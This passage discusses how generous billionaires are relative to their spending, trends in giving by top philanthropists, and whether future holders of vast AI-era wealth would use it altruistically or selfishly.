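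Billionaires look more generous if we compare their gifts with what they spend instead of what they earn. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that 20 to 50 percent of billionaires' spending may go to charity, since they reinvest most of their income. On that measure, they behave a little like Dan, who gives more once his own wants are met. Some may plan to give the reinvested money away later, but others may be keeping it to control a company or stay richer than their rivals, which would be a selfish want that is never fully met.

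The trend isn't encouraging either. TBS's *America's most generous givers* reports that the 25 leading American philanthropists had given $275 billion by the end of 2025, or 14 percent of their combined wealth. The total was $34 billion higher than a year earlier, but the percentage was the lowest since 2021 because their fortunes had grown faster than their gifts.

Rich people may also find it hard to give away money well. Billionaires who signed the Giving Pledge promised to donate most of their fortunes. Two advisers to wealthy donors, writing in Fortune (2026), call the results "underwhelming" and blame the difficulty of large-scale giving rather than a lack of goodwill. An AI could remove that difficulty by finding good projects to fund and carrying them out.

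New fortunes may provide a better test. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and donors from Anthropic could have about $400 billion for philanthropy and might spend around 10 percent of it a year. That $40 billion would be nearly as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse think all billionaires now give. But the estimate depends on the value of two companies, and people who set aside money for charity before they become rich aren't typical of the rich.

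Unlike a billionaire, a controller would have no rivals to outspend and no company to lose, so he could give away galaxies without weakening his position. But advanced technology would give him selfish uses for wealth that no billionaire has now, such as creating a trillion happy copies of himself. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a larger share of resources to go to altruism in the future than today, but they don't think the argument from diminishing returns shows that most will. They guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people whose wants keep growing with wealth as among people in general. If 1 percent of all people were altruists of the kind they have in mind, about 10 percent of the people with such wants would be, and the other 90 percent would pursue something else.
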